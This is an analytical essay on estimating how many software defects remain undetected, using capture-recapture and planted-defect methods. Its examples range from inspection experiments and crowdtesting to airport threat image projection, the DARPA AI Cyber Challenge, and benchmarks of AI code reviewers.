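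The inspectors also had help from people with a list of the real defects, who removed false findings and matched reports of the same defect. An ordinary inspection team has to do both without such a list.

The totals are uncertain. Wohlin and colleagues knew how many spelling and grammar errors they had planted, but the totals for the satellite documents counted defects that NASA discovered later. Like the count of 38 known faults in Space, these totals omit any defect that nobody noticed. One satellite document had 18 known defects in the first experiment and 15 in the second, after the organizers had rewritten some ambiguous sentences, so the listed total depended partly on how clear people thought the wording was.

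Defects missing from the list make the estimates look more accurate than they are. An estimate of 14 for a document with 15 listed defects has an error of −7 percent. If the document also contained 5 defects that neither NASA nor any of the inspectors had noticed, the error would be −30 percent.

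## Records from organizations that used these methods

In ordinary work, an organization has no complete list of defects to check an estimate against. It can compare the estimate only with its reviewers' impressions or with defects that testers or customers find later.

### Design reviews at AT&T

Eick and colleagues at AT&T (1992) applied capture-recapture to 13 review sessions on the requirements and designs of software features. They based their estimates on the faults that reviewers recorded during their ordinary preparation, which each reviewer did alone before the session.

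El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, mentioned only one check on capture-recapture estimates, which was that they had matched the inspectors' intuition. This is weak evidence, because the inspectors' intuition and the overlap between their lists come from the same reading. Inspectors who all find only the obvious faults will probably also feel that they have been thorough.

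Defects that appear after release provide a better test. In *Estimating the number of components with defects*, Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues used capture-recapture, curve fitting and an experience-based method to estimate how many components of a system would have defects after release. They reported that the methods worked "quite well". Counting components makes such a test easier, because one confirmed customer report shows that a component is defective. But the count does not show how many defects each component has, and it misses components whose defects no customer has noticed.

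### Inspectors' own judgments at Bosch Telecom

El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich wondered whether developers could estimate defects well enough by intuition alone. In 1998 they ran training sessions for 30 developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. Each developer read one of three C modules with a one-page checklist, then estimated what percentage of its defects they had found. A developer who had found 15 defects and thought this was 75 percent of them was in effect estimating a total of 20.

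The modules came from running systems, but their true defect totals were known because the module's author or another experienced developer had planted defects meant to be typical of those that testing usually finds. When a developer reported a real defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it. The final totals were between 8 and 11 per module.

The median error of the estimated totals was zero, and half of the estimates were between 25 percent too low and 21 percent too high. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, greatly overestimated the total because they judged their own effectiveness far too low. The researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy and experience with C or with the application.

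These errors look small compared with the median underestimates of 36 to 52 percent for pairs of inspectors reading the NASA documents. But the Bosch developers read different material, with planted defects, and the researchers did not compare the developers' judgments with capture-recapture estimates from the same readings. El Emam and colleagues therefore did not recommend replacing the statistical methods. They suggested starting with judgments because these take almost no effort. One inspector answers one question, and nobody has to match reports from different people.

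They also reported that decisions based on the judgments were almost never worse than the usual practice of not inspecting again, and were much better when the quality requirement was strict. As in the simulations with two inspectors, the usual practice is easy to beat under a strict requirement, because passing the document is then nearly always the wrong decision.

Pressure can also distort judgments, since a team that is behind schedule may exaggerate how much it has found in order to pass the document. El Emam and colleagues proposed holding the people who make the estimates accountable for the document's quality, but an organization can do this only if it later learns what those people missed. El Emam and colleagues also proposed using judgments to evaluate capture-recapture where the true total is unknown, which would in effect repeat AT&T's comparison with intuition.

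### Expert judgment and project records in space software

Another approach combines judgment with an organization's records. Kläs, Nakao and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment*, developed a model for independent reviews of the requirements for critical space software. It starts from the relation

defects found = defects present × detection rate

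Experts list the main influences on each factor on the right, such as time pressure on the developers or the experience of the reviewers. They estimate the minimum, most likely and maximum amount each influence could change the result between the best and worst realistic cases. Past projects supply the baseline, and a simulation combines the experts' ranges into a probability distribution.

The model's average error on existing project data was 29.6 percent, compared with 76.5 percent for the best model that used only data. The method can work with as few as four or five past projects, whereas purely statistical models may need records of more than 100 inspections.

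Predicting how many defects a review will find helps with planning, but even an accurate prediction gives little indication of how many the review will miss. The number found depends on both how many defects are present and what share of them the review detects, and separating the two relies on the experts' judgment or on evidence from later stages of the project.

### Deciding when to stop crowdtesting

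The largest set of industrial data comes from crowdtesting, in which a company pays online workers to test its software and report bugs. Managers at one of China's largest crowdtesting platforms usually closed a task after a fixed period, such as five days, or a fixed number of workers, such as 400. Late in a task, most reports were duplicates.

Wang and colleagues built a system called iSENSE to close tasks earlier. It updates a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of bugs after every batch of eight reports. In its strictest setting, it closes the task when the number of bugs found equals the estimate and the estimate has stayed the same for two batches in a row. The researchers replayed 218 tasks, with 46,434 reports, that the platform had completed in 2017 to see when iSENSE would have closed them.

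In a companion study of the same tasks, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, tried several simpler ways of deciding when to stop. One closed a task after about 20 consecutive reports without a new bug and did not estimate a total.

| Stopping rule | Median share of known bugs found | Median share of reports saved |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 reports without a new bug | 91.3% | 49.4% |
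| Latest batch compared with all earlier ones (Lincoln-Petersen) | 92.6% | 47.5% |
| Chao's estimator, bugs differ in difficulty | 90.0% | 40.7% |
| Jackknife, bugs differ in difficulty | 95.6% | 6.5% |
| iSENSE, set to stop at 90% of the estimated total | 92.3% | 44.9% |
| iSENSE, set to stop at 100% of the estimated total | 100% | 29.9% |

The simple rule did about as well as the best capture-recapture methods, and algebra helps explain why. Suppose the earlier batches contain a bugs, the latest contains b, and m bugs appear in both groups. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is ab/m, and the number of different bugs found is a + b − m. These are equal only if (a − m)(b − m) = 0, so one group must contain every bug in the other. In practice, this happens when the latest batch contains no new bugs, so waiting for the estimate to match the number found is another way of waiting for new bugs to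 stop appearing.

In 19 of the 218 tasks, new bugs stopped appearing for a while and then arrived in large numbers again. All eight methods in the companion study tended to close these tasks too early. Some pauses are due to chance. The average task had 26 bugs in 213 reports, or about one new bug in every eight reports. If new bugs arrived at random at that constant rate, about 7 percent of stretches of 20 reports would contain none.

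An estimate of the total lets a manager choose a target, such as finding 80 percent of the bugs. Wang and colleagues set the Lincoln-Petersen method to stop testing at 80 percent, but the median task stopped with only 65 percent of its bugs found, because the method usually underestimated the total. iSENSE, which uses a different estimator and stops only after the estimate settles, reached a median of 89 percent with the same target.

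These percentages all treat the bugs known at the end of the original task as the total, so they leave out any that no worker reported. The known totals in the inspection experiments also left out unreported defects. Using such a total makes an estimator that correctly predicts undiscovered bugs look worse than it is. The jackknife saved few reports because it kept predicting more bugs than the workers had found, and the data cannot show whether those bugs existed.

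The platform ran about 1,000 tasks a year at roughly 3,000 yuan each, so the researchers calculated that the simple rule's 49 percent saving would be worth 1.47 million yuan a year, or about $245,000. This figure is a projection from past tasks, and the platform was only beginning to deploy iSENSE when the researchers described it.

### Projected weapons in airport baggage screening

Airports plant known targets in live baggage screening every day. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag while a security officer screens it. The computer records whether the officer reports the weapon and shows the officer the result. The weapon exists only in the image, so missing it puts nothing dangerous on the aircraft.

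The resulting hit rate is the share of planted items that officers detect, and airports use it mainly to assess staff. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. In the United States, officers who miss a secret monthly target may also have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of Congress.

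Mills's formula isn't useful for estimating how many bombs get through, because officers hardly ever find a real one. If they have found none, the formula gives an estimate of zero whether they catch 90 percent of the projected images or 10 percent. That percentage does indicate the chance of catching a real bomb if one appears, provided that real bombs are about as easy to see as projected ones.

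Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) tested part of this assumption in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. They had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 images from its machines, where the average hit rate was 88 percent. They deliberately included extra missed images and, after correcting for this, found that 34 percent of projected threats looked unrealistic in at least one respect. Some seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

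Such flaws appeared in 65 percent of the images that projected threats onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those that projected them onto bags. Among the bag images, flaws were less common when the threat was harder to recognize or was covered by other objects, so the unrealistic images were probably easier to detect. If officers caught every unrealistic image, the overall hit rate of 88 percent would mean that they missed 18 percent of the realistic images, compared with 12 percent of all images.

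Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that the system still serves its purpose but airports should reduce the flaws. They also warned that officers might learn to look for signs of projection instead of prohibited items. In that case, the hit rate could rise while detection of real weapons fell.

Projection tests only how well an officer reads an X-ray image. In 2015, government investigators tested more of the checkpoint by walking through with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. Covert tests are closer to a real attack, but their results can be hard to interpret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had judged that pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes were unreliable.

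In the software studies described so far, researchers planted defects in experiments or exercises, not in work awaiting release. The Bosch developers read code from running systems, which is close to ordinary conditions, but they did so on a training course. A planted software defect also creates a risk that a projected weapon does not, because somebody has to remove it before the code goes into use.

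### How the frequency of targets changes detection

Airports also project threat images because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which searchers detected a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. When targets were rare, searchers also raised fewer false alarms and decided more quickly that no target was present. Recordings of their eye movements showed that they looked directly at fewer objects.

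The drop in false alarms suggests that searchers demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Suppose that a searcher's suspicion varies from image to image with a normal distribution, and that a weapon raises the average by two standard deviations. A searcher who reports anything above the midpoint between the two averages catches 84 percent of weapons and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of harmless bags. Raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations reduces these figures to 58 percent and 4 percent, although the searcher can tell weapons from harmless objects as well as before.

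Planting targets can therefore change the detection rate it is supposed to measure. If an airport projected weapons in only one week of each month, the hit rate for that week would probably be higher than the detection rate in the other three. If it projects them all the time, officers search for real weapons with the same extra attention, and the hit rate reflects their normal working conditions. Weinberg expected planted errors to have a similar effect on programmers. But airports cannot put weapons in half of all images, so the effect there may be smaller than in the experiments.

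### Adoption and the missing test of accuracy

Projection has spread further than the software methods, partly because many countries require it, but collecting the results has been difficult. GAO found in 2016 that individual US airports had not sent complete results to the national database in any of the years it examined, because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. This limited the TSA's ability to use the data to improve training. The TSA later carried out GAO's recommendation to collect complete results.

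Software organizations have had less reason to collect such data. El Emam and colleagues named only two industrial uses apart from AT&T's, one in telecommunications projects and one at the insurer Allianz, which used the detection profile method. They also noted that most organizations did not routinely reinspect documents, so an estimate of the remaining defects would not have affected any regular decision.

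Even makers of safety-critical software, such as flight controls, do not have to estimate how many faults remain. In *Prediction of Undetected Faults in Safety-Critical Software*, Sundell, Torkar and colleagues explained that manufacturers justify their reliability claims by following a development standard, which gives no figure for the remaining faults. They proposed estimating undetected faults from at least 1,000 random tests and the number of times those tests encountered known faults. They checked the idea by simulation, not on a manufacturer's records.

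An organization that estimates remaining defects can more easily discover that an estimate was too low than that it was too high. If it estimates 2 defects and customers report 7 that were present at the time of the review, the estimate was too low. If it estimates 10 and customers report 4, the other 6 may not exist, or they may be errors that would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

A second inspection would provide earlier evidence, but teams that follow the estimates reinspect only documents with high estimates. They would rarely discover a document that had passed because its estimate was much too low. To detect such cases, an organization would have to reinspect a random sample of the documents it had passed.

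## AI reviewers tested on planted defects

Competitions and benchmarks for AI reviewers can provide a complete list of planted defects and several reviewers searching the same code separately, both of which working organizations rarely have.

In 2024, OpenAI used planted defects to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. OpenAI reported that the model caught more bugs than people paid to review code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. For ChatGPT's natural errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63 percent of the time. That figure measures preference rather than detection, so it cannot go into a seeding estimate. Training on planted bugs might also make a reviewer better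 at finding planted bugs than natural ones, in which case a seeding estimate of undetected errors would be too low.

### The DARPA competition

The largest test of AI reviewers on planted defects was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in summer 2025. Seven teams entered automated systems that combined language models with conventional testing tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help and searched code from 24 open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

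The organizers had planted 63 security flaws in the code, and the seven systems together found 54 of them, or 86 percent. At the award ceremony, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* gave the figure as 54 of 70, or 77 percent. DARPA later recounted the planted flaws and corrected the total in its press release, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The release refers to "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of planted flaws. The final had 53 challenges, of which 48 counted towards the score.

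The systems also found natural flaws. DARPA reported 18, so Mills's formula gives

natural flaws in all = 18 × 63 / 54 = 21

and about 3 remain unfound. With the original count of 70 planted flaws, the estimate would have been about 23, with 5 unfound.

The number of natural finds is also uncertain. DARPA gave its figure before the projects' maintainers had dealt with all the reports. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 natural flaws, 10 in C code and 15 in Java, while daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, gives 27 in its summary of a later post about the competition. The systems missed a sixth as many planted flaws as they found (9 against 54), and the formula applies the same ratio to natural flaws. It gives about 4 unfound natural flaws if the systems found 25, and 4.5 if they found 27.

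Finding 54 of 63 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate of 75 to 92 percent. At those rates, the 25 natural flaws found would imply a total of 27 to 33, leaving between 2 and 8 unfound.

### Which natural flaws counted

The estimate covers only a small part of what could be wrong with the code. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required a system to prove each flaw by supplying an input that caused a crash. The input had to go through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. A natural flaw that no harness could reach did not count, however serious it was.

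In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems examined a proposed change to the code, and a flaw counted only if the change had introduced or exposed it. Older flaws elsewhere in the project did not count. An estimate of 4 unfound flaws in 54 million lines of code therefore covers only flaws that met these conditions.

One advantage of requiring a crash was that the organizers could run each input and reject false findings. Of the 241 crash reports that counted towards the teams' accuracy, 203 (84 percent) were correct.

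Seven of the 24 projects had no planted flaws. The systems found natural flaws in two of these seven, so the estimate applies a detection rate measured in some projects to code in others.

### How hard the planted flaws were

The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on past vulnerabilities. They avoided exact copies because the language models might have seen the originals in training. A few of the 63 flaws were natural ones that turned up while the organizers were preparing the challenges.

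Zhang and colleagues measured how hard the 63 flaws were to find by running an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes. It found 34 within six hours. The organizers had intended many of the flaws in three of the projects to be easy to find, because those challenges were for testing whether the systems could repair flaws and recognize duplicates.

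The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Since they found 54 in all, they must have found 32 of the 34 easier ones. This allows a separate estimate for each level of difficulty:

| Planted flaws | Number | Found by the systems | Natural flaws in all, if equally hard to find | Unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer found them | 34 | 32 (94%) | 27 | 2 |
| Fuzzer missed them | 29 | 22 (76%) | 33 | 8 |
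| All | 63 | 54 (86%) | 29 | 4 |

The second row is probably the better guide for most of the projects. The organizers chose projects that used OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software, although they enrolled some specifically for the competition. In a project that had used the service for years, developers would probably already have fixed any natural flaw that a fuzzer could find in six hours, so planting such flaws inflates the detection rate.

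The natural and planted flaws also differed in type. Most of the natural Java flaws that the systems found made the program run out of memory or overflow its stack, while many of the planted ones let an attacker read forbidden files or run commands. It is hard to tell which way this biases the estimate, because we don't know the types of natural flaws that the systems missed.

Difficulty also depended on what the reviewer had to do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, examined the flaws planted in his software and described them in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) as straightforward and not very well hidden. Three of the six were near-duplicates, in which the organizers had added support for an invented protocol and made the code use an invalid memory address. But for two of these three, none of the seven systems produced an input that triggered the flaw. The input had to pass through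 encryption or similar calculations before it reached the flaw, and the language models kept getting those calculations wrong. A reviewer who only had to point to the faulty line might have found both immediately.

### Checking the estimate against other finds

One team's results provide a partial test of the seeding formula. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* reports that the team found 28 flaws, 6 of them natural, so it found 22 of the 63 planted flaws, or 35 percent. From these figures alone, the team would have estimated 6 × 63 / 22, or about 17 natural flaws. The seven teams together found 25 natural flaws, so the estimate was too low even without counting flaws that nobody found. FuzzingBrain found at most 24 percent of the natural flaws, compared with 35 percent of the planted ones, but with only 6 natural finds, chance alone could explain the difference.

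The group's rate of 86 percent would be a poor guide to a single system. On the same figures, an organization that ran only FuzzingBrain's system and assumed that it found 86 percent of flaws would estimate that 1 natural flaw remained, when at least 19 did.

Later discoveries are less useful as a test. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that FuzzingBrain's system has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, but the ones it names are in software that was not part of the final. Stenberg says another AI tool, ZeroPath, reported over 600 potential issues in curl in 2025. Some were correct and some were not, and many might not have met the competition's rules even if real. A fair test would run stronger systems on the same code versions and harnesses used in the final and count the new crashes. More than 8 new natural flaws would show that even the higher estimate in the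 table was too low.

### Capture-recapture on the seven teams' finds

Capture-recapture also suits seven systems searching the same code separately. The model Mt, which allows reviewers to differ in skill but treats all flaws as equally easy to find, needs only the number of flaws each team found and the number of different flaws all the teams found combined. The first comes from the counts of correct crash reports in Zhang and colleagues' study. The second is 79, made up of 54 planted flaws and 25 natural ones.

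If the total is N and a team found n flaws, it missed a share 1 − n/N. If the teams' finds are independent, multiplying these shares gives the share that every team missed. The maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the N at which that share equals the share of flaws not among the 79 found. Here it is about 82:

| Team | Flaws found | Share missed if the total is 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 48% |
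| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 50% |
| Theori | 34 | 59% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 66% |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 66% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 66% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 99% |

The product of the last column is about 4 percent, and 4 percent of 82 is 3, so the model predicts that the teams missed 3 flaws, planted and natural together. They actually missed 9 planted flaws, plus any natural ones still unknown. Using DARPA's count of 18 natural finds lowers the prediction to 2.

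The error is in the direction theory predicts when some defects are much harder to find than others. At least six of the nine missed flaws were hard for every team: the two in curl behind difficult calculations and four in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. System breakdowns probably added to the error. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases, but Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third and Theori's after the fourth. Fewer systems were therefore looking for the flaws released later, so the teams' finds overlapped more on the early challenges than independent finds would have.

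An estimator that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others, such as Chao's, might have come closer, but it requires knowing how many teams found each flaw, which cannot be worked out from the teams' totals.

In this competition, the planted flaws revealed an error in the capture-recapture estimate. From the seven lists alone, a manager would have concluded that the search was 96 percent complete. But the code contained at least 88 flaws, so the search was at most 90 percent complete.

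### Several planted defects in one file

The PDFBox challenge also shows how planted defects can interfere with each other. The organizers placed six flaws behind a single harness, and several of the flaws made the program run for too long. Once a system triggered one of these, repeated timeouts kept it from reaching two of the others. It might have found those two if they had been the only flaws there.

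Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, tested the effect of the number of planted flaws on language models that read code without running it. They took 1,000 source files in each of four programming languages and asked a model to rewrite each file with 1, 3, 5 or 9 security flaws. Five models then read the files with a list of 25 types of flaw and named every type they thought was present. The table shows the average share of the planted types that three of the models named:

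| Model and language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, C | 91% | 55% | 44% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini, C | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Python | 49% | 36% | 42% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 55% | 38% | 48% | 50% |

In C, the detection rate fell steeply as the number of flaws rose. Qwen2.5-72B named more types in the files with more flaws, but only 3.5 on average when there were supposed to be 9. Pushkar and colleagues concluded that models tend to give up after finding a few flaws. The Python results do not fit this explanation well, because the rates fell at first and then recovered. (The published Python results for a fifth model, from Mistral, are identical to its C results in every figure, presumably because of a copying error.)

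The model that planted the flaws may also have contributed to the fall by inserting fewer than it was supposed to, since fitting nine flaws into one file without breaking it is harder than fitting in one. If it had inserted only about four of the nine, a reviewer that found 91 percent of the flaws actually present would have scored 39 percent.

The reviewers' precision was close to 100 percent in nearly every condition, which is another reason for caution. The files came from ordinary public code, which often has natural flaws, and correctly reporting one of those would have lowered a model's precision. Models that search thoroughly should have reported such flaws fairly often.

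If the crowding effect is real, its consequences depend on how a team uses the planted defects. Mills's formula still gives the correct total if crowding lowers the detection rates for planted and natural defects by the same proportion within one review, but the reviewer misses more natural defects than usual.

The error appears when a team measures the detection rate in one review and applies it to another. Suppose a reviewer catches 39 percent of the defects in test files with nine defects each, then finds 30 natural defects in ordinary files with one each. Dividing 30 by 39 percent gives an estimated total of 77. If the reviewer's rate in ordinary files is 91 percent, the true total is about 33, so the estimate is 44 too high. In airport screening, by contrast, planting targets probably raises the detection rate.

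The five models date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current reviewers. A team can test whether the number of defects per file affects its own reviewer by planting one defect in some files and several in others. If the detection rates differ, the team should plant about as many defects per file as its files naturally contain.

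### Test sets from past incidents

An organization can use real defects from its past instead of inventing them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) did this at Airbnb in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. They collected security flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb engineers had found in the company's code and that developers had since fixed. Each flaw must have been present just before its fix and absent just after, so the company's records include a version of the code known to contain it.

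An AI agent was tested on two sets of code. In the first, it reviewed the 40 code changes that had introduced the flaws, as if they had not yet gone into use. In the second, it searched 49 versions of the code from just before a fix. The agent was not told what flaw to look for, or whether there was one. A second model then compared the agent's findings with the original report and judged whether acting on them would have largely solved the problem.

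| Model | Reviewing the change, 40 flaws | 95% interval | Searching existing code, 49 flaws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 38–67% | 61% | 47–74% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 20–48% | 71% | 58–82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18% | 9–32% | 37% | 25–51% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, but the differences between the two tasks are still informative. Sonnet 4.6 found less than a third of the flaws when it reviewed changes and more than two thirds when it searched existing code. The sets contained somewhat different flaws, and the instructions also differed. Airbnb's usual instructions for code changes told the agent that missing a theoretical problem was better than raising a false alarm. The instructions for existing code told it to map the system and trace how data moved through it. The agents also started from a list of files, which probably made the search easier.

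Opus 4.7 opened no files in 12 of its 40 reviews of changes. It looked only at the change, judged it harmless and reported nothing. These were mostly very small changes, such as a single altered parameter, where a permissions flaw can be hard to see. A detection rate therefore applies only to the model, instructions and task it was measured with, and a team that changes any of them has to measure the rate again.

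The confidence intervals are too wide for a precise estimate of residual defects. If GPT-5.5 found 30 natural flaws in new code changes, its measured detection rate would imply a total of about 57, with a confidence interval of 45 to 80. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because each result comes from a single run and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had not checked the judging model against human decisions on a large scale. The judging model was also GPT-5.5, so it may have favoured its own findings.

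#### How past flaws were selected

All the flaws in these sets occurred naturally. Airbnb's internal reports were private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training. But the sets are not a random sample of the flaws in Airbnb's code.

Every flaw was one that somebody had eventually found. The three sources also produced far more access-permission flaws than other kinds. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri sampled the two groups separately to adjust the mix, but admitted that choosing the proportions was partly a matter of judgment.

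Building the sets removed more of the difficult cases. The first set left out flaws that had developed over several code changes or that came from other people's software. The second included only flaws that a language model, given the original report, could recognize in the code before the fix and confirm were gone afterwards. This probably made the detection rate for existing code too high.

The company's earlier reviews create a selection effect in the other direction. Suppose 100 flaws reach review, the existing checks catch 70, and people later discover 20 of the 30 that got through. Only those 20 can enter the test set. An agent that finds half of them could have stopped about 10 flaws that the existing checks missed. But it would probably find a larger share of the 70 flaws that the checks caught and a smaller share of the 10 that nobody has discovered.

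The rate is therefore better suited to deciding whether to add an agent to an existing review than to calculating how many flaws remain afterwards. Airbnb also did not select flaws from code written by AI agents, which may make different mistakes from the company's developers.

Collecting enough past flaws takes time, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest planting as one way to enlarge the sets. Security engineers would submit code changes with deliberate flaws for review but never merge them, which would remove the risk of leaving a planted flaw in working software. The engineers would again face the problem of making invented flaws as hard to find as natural ones, although past incidents could provide a comparison. If an agent caught 80 percent of the planted flaws but only 50 percent of the past ones, the team would have good reason to distrust an estimate based on the planted flaws alone.

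## Overlap between AI reviewers when the true count is unknown

Most teams that use AI reviewers have no list of planted flaws to check them against. AI has, however, removed much of the cost that once kept teams from using capture-recapture. A team can run one model five times, or send the same code to five models, and compare the lists of flaws the same day. The estimate depends on whether these runs or models behave like separate reviewers, each able to find flaws another missed.

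### Repeated runs of one model

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each. They compared the findings with a list of 44 security flaws reported by Snyk Code, a program that scans source code without running it. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells that program. In a post about the test, Snyk (2026) acknowledged that the list would be "circular if treated as a universal truth set".

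Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 of the 44 listed flaws in all five runs and missed the other 19 every time. Capture-recapture would estimate from these runs that no flaws remained. For any two runs, the Lincoln-Petersen formula gives 25 × 25 / 25 = 25, and Chao's formula adds nothing because no flaw was matched in only one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a related model, matched 36 of the 44 flaws, including at least 11 of the 19 that Opus missed.

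Matching 25 of 44 is a detection rate of 57 percent, but the paper reports a recall of 68 percent for this configuration. Snyk probably calculated recall for each application and averaged the ten results. For example, a model that finds both flaws in one application and 3 of 10 in another has found 5 of 12, or 42 percent, but the average of 100 and 30 percent is 65 percent. The paper's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is consistent with this explanation. The reported precision of 91.5 percent and recall of 68.0 percent would give an F1 of 78.0 percent. The paper gives 75.4, and averaging over applications can produce such a gap.

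Repeating a run measures how consistent a model is. In the most extreme form of unequal detectability, the model finds certain flaws every time and never finds the rest, so its lists are identical no matter how many flaws it misses.

The findings that were not on Snyk's list behaved very differently. Counting each configuration separately, there were 161 of them:

| Runs in which the finding appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
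|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings outside the list | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

Chao's formula, corrected for five runs, would add about 107 findings to these 161. Some of the 161 were false, some were about matters the list did not cover, and at least one was probably a real flaw that Snyk Code had missed. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how many real flaws remain.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of flaw, regardless of where in the application it was. Two findings outside the list counted as the same only if they had the same type, file and line. If a model reported one problem at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the scoring would have counted it as two singletons.

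Without Snyk's list, a team would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 at medium effort was more thorough than Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort. Sonnet matched 11 more of the listed flaws, but at least 37 of its 96 different findings were singletons, so its search would have looked unfinished. Opus's search would have looked complete because none of its 30 different findings were singletons.

A team also cannot assume that a finding is real just because repeated runs report it. All 25 model runs on one application reported a database attack (SQL injection) through a function that only printed the query and returned an empty result. In another application, all 25 runs reported a similar attack that was probably possible. Neither finding was on the list, so their records were identical.

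*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that turns past security flaws into search rules, finds the places in a program that match a rule and asks a language model to examine each one. The researchers say that some kinds of flaw may have no corresponding rule, such as race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of events. The model never examines a flaw that matches none of the rules, however many times the scan is repeated.

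### Pairs of reviewers checked against a list

A different model or tool may find flaws that repeated runs cannot. Snyk's next benchmark can be used to test this because its list of flaws did not come from any tool's output. Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled 108 flaws in 20 web applications for *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. Some came with deliberately vulnerable applications, and the researchers planted others with the help of AI models. They confirmed each flaw by attacking it. The researchers again all worked for Snyk.

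A finding counted only if it located both the point where an attacker's data entered the program and the point where it did harm, each to within two lines. The paper doesn't estimate totals from the overlaps, but it gives enough counts to apply the Lincoln-Petersen formula to three pairs of reviewers:

| Pair | Found by both | Only the first | Only the second | Estimated missed | Actually missed, of 108 |
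|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, both in Claude Code | 71 | 14 | 2 | 0.4 | 21 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex Security | 31 | 54 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code and Snyk Code | 73 | 12 | 16 | 2.6 | 7 |

All three estimates are too low. The two Claude models, which ran in the same software with the same instructions, appear from their estimate to have found everything, but they missed a fifth of the listed flaws. Pairing Opus with Snyk Code, which is not a language model, left far fewer flaws undetected, but the estimate was still less than half the true number.

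The middle row is harder to interpret because Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, often reported the right file but a line too far above the flaw. Some of its apparent misses were therefore flaws it had detected, and the scoring rule probably made this pair look less thorough than it was.

For Opus and Snyk Code, the error comes from flaws that involve more than one file. Of these 62 flaws, both reviewers found 46, Snyk Code alone found 3, and Opus alone found 7. The formula gives 3 × 7 / 46, or about half a missed flaw, but the reviewers missed 6. For the 46 flaws within a single file, it gives 2.4 missed flaws, but the reviewers missed only 1.

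At least 3 of the 6 involved data passing from the server to a web page in the user's browser. None of the seven configurations the researchers scored this way found those 3, although the seven included Snyk Code and models from two developers. Adding more reviewers of the same kinds would not have revealed those 3.

Shared instructions can also make reviewers miss the same flaws. Under the instructions in Claude Code's built-in security review, the model had to ignore one class of flaw and report two others only if it was extremely confident. Opus matched 9 of the list's 20 flaws in these classes. When Tal and colleagues replaced the built-in instructions with a general request for an audit, the same model matched 16. Two reviewers with the original instructions would tend to omit the same classes, and the agreement between their lists would make their reviews seem more thorough than they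 were.

Better instructions did not make the estimate more accurate. In the run with the general request, which covered 19 of the applications, Opus matched 93 of 105 flaws and Snyk Code matched 87, with 82 in common. The estimated number missed fell to 0.7, but together they still missed 7.

The list of 108 was incomplete. The AI reviewers reported at least seven real flaws that were neither on the list nor among Snyk Code's findings. The researchers examined only findings that several configurations had reported, so they could not tell how many more there were.

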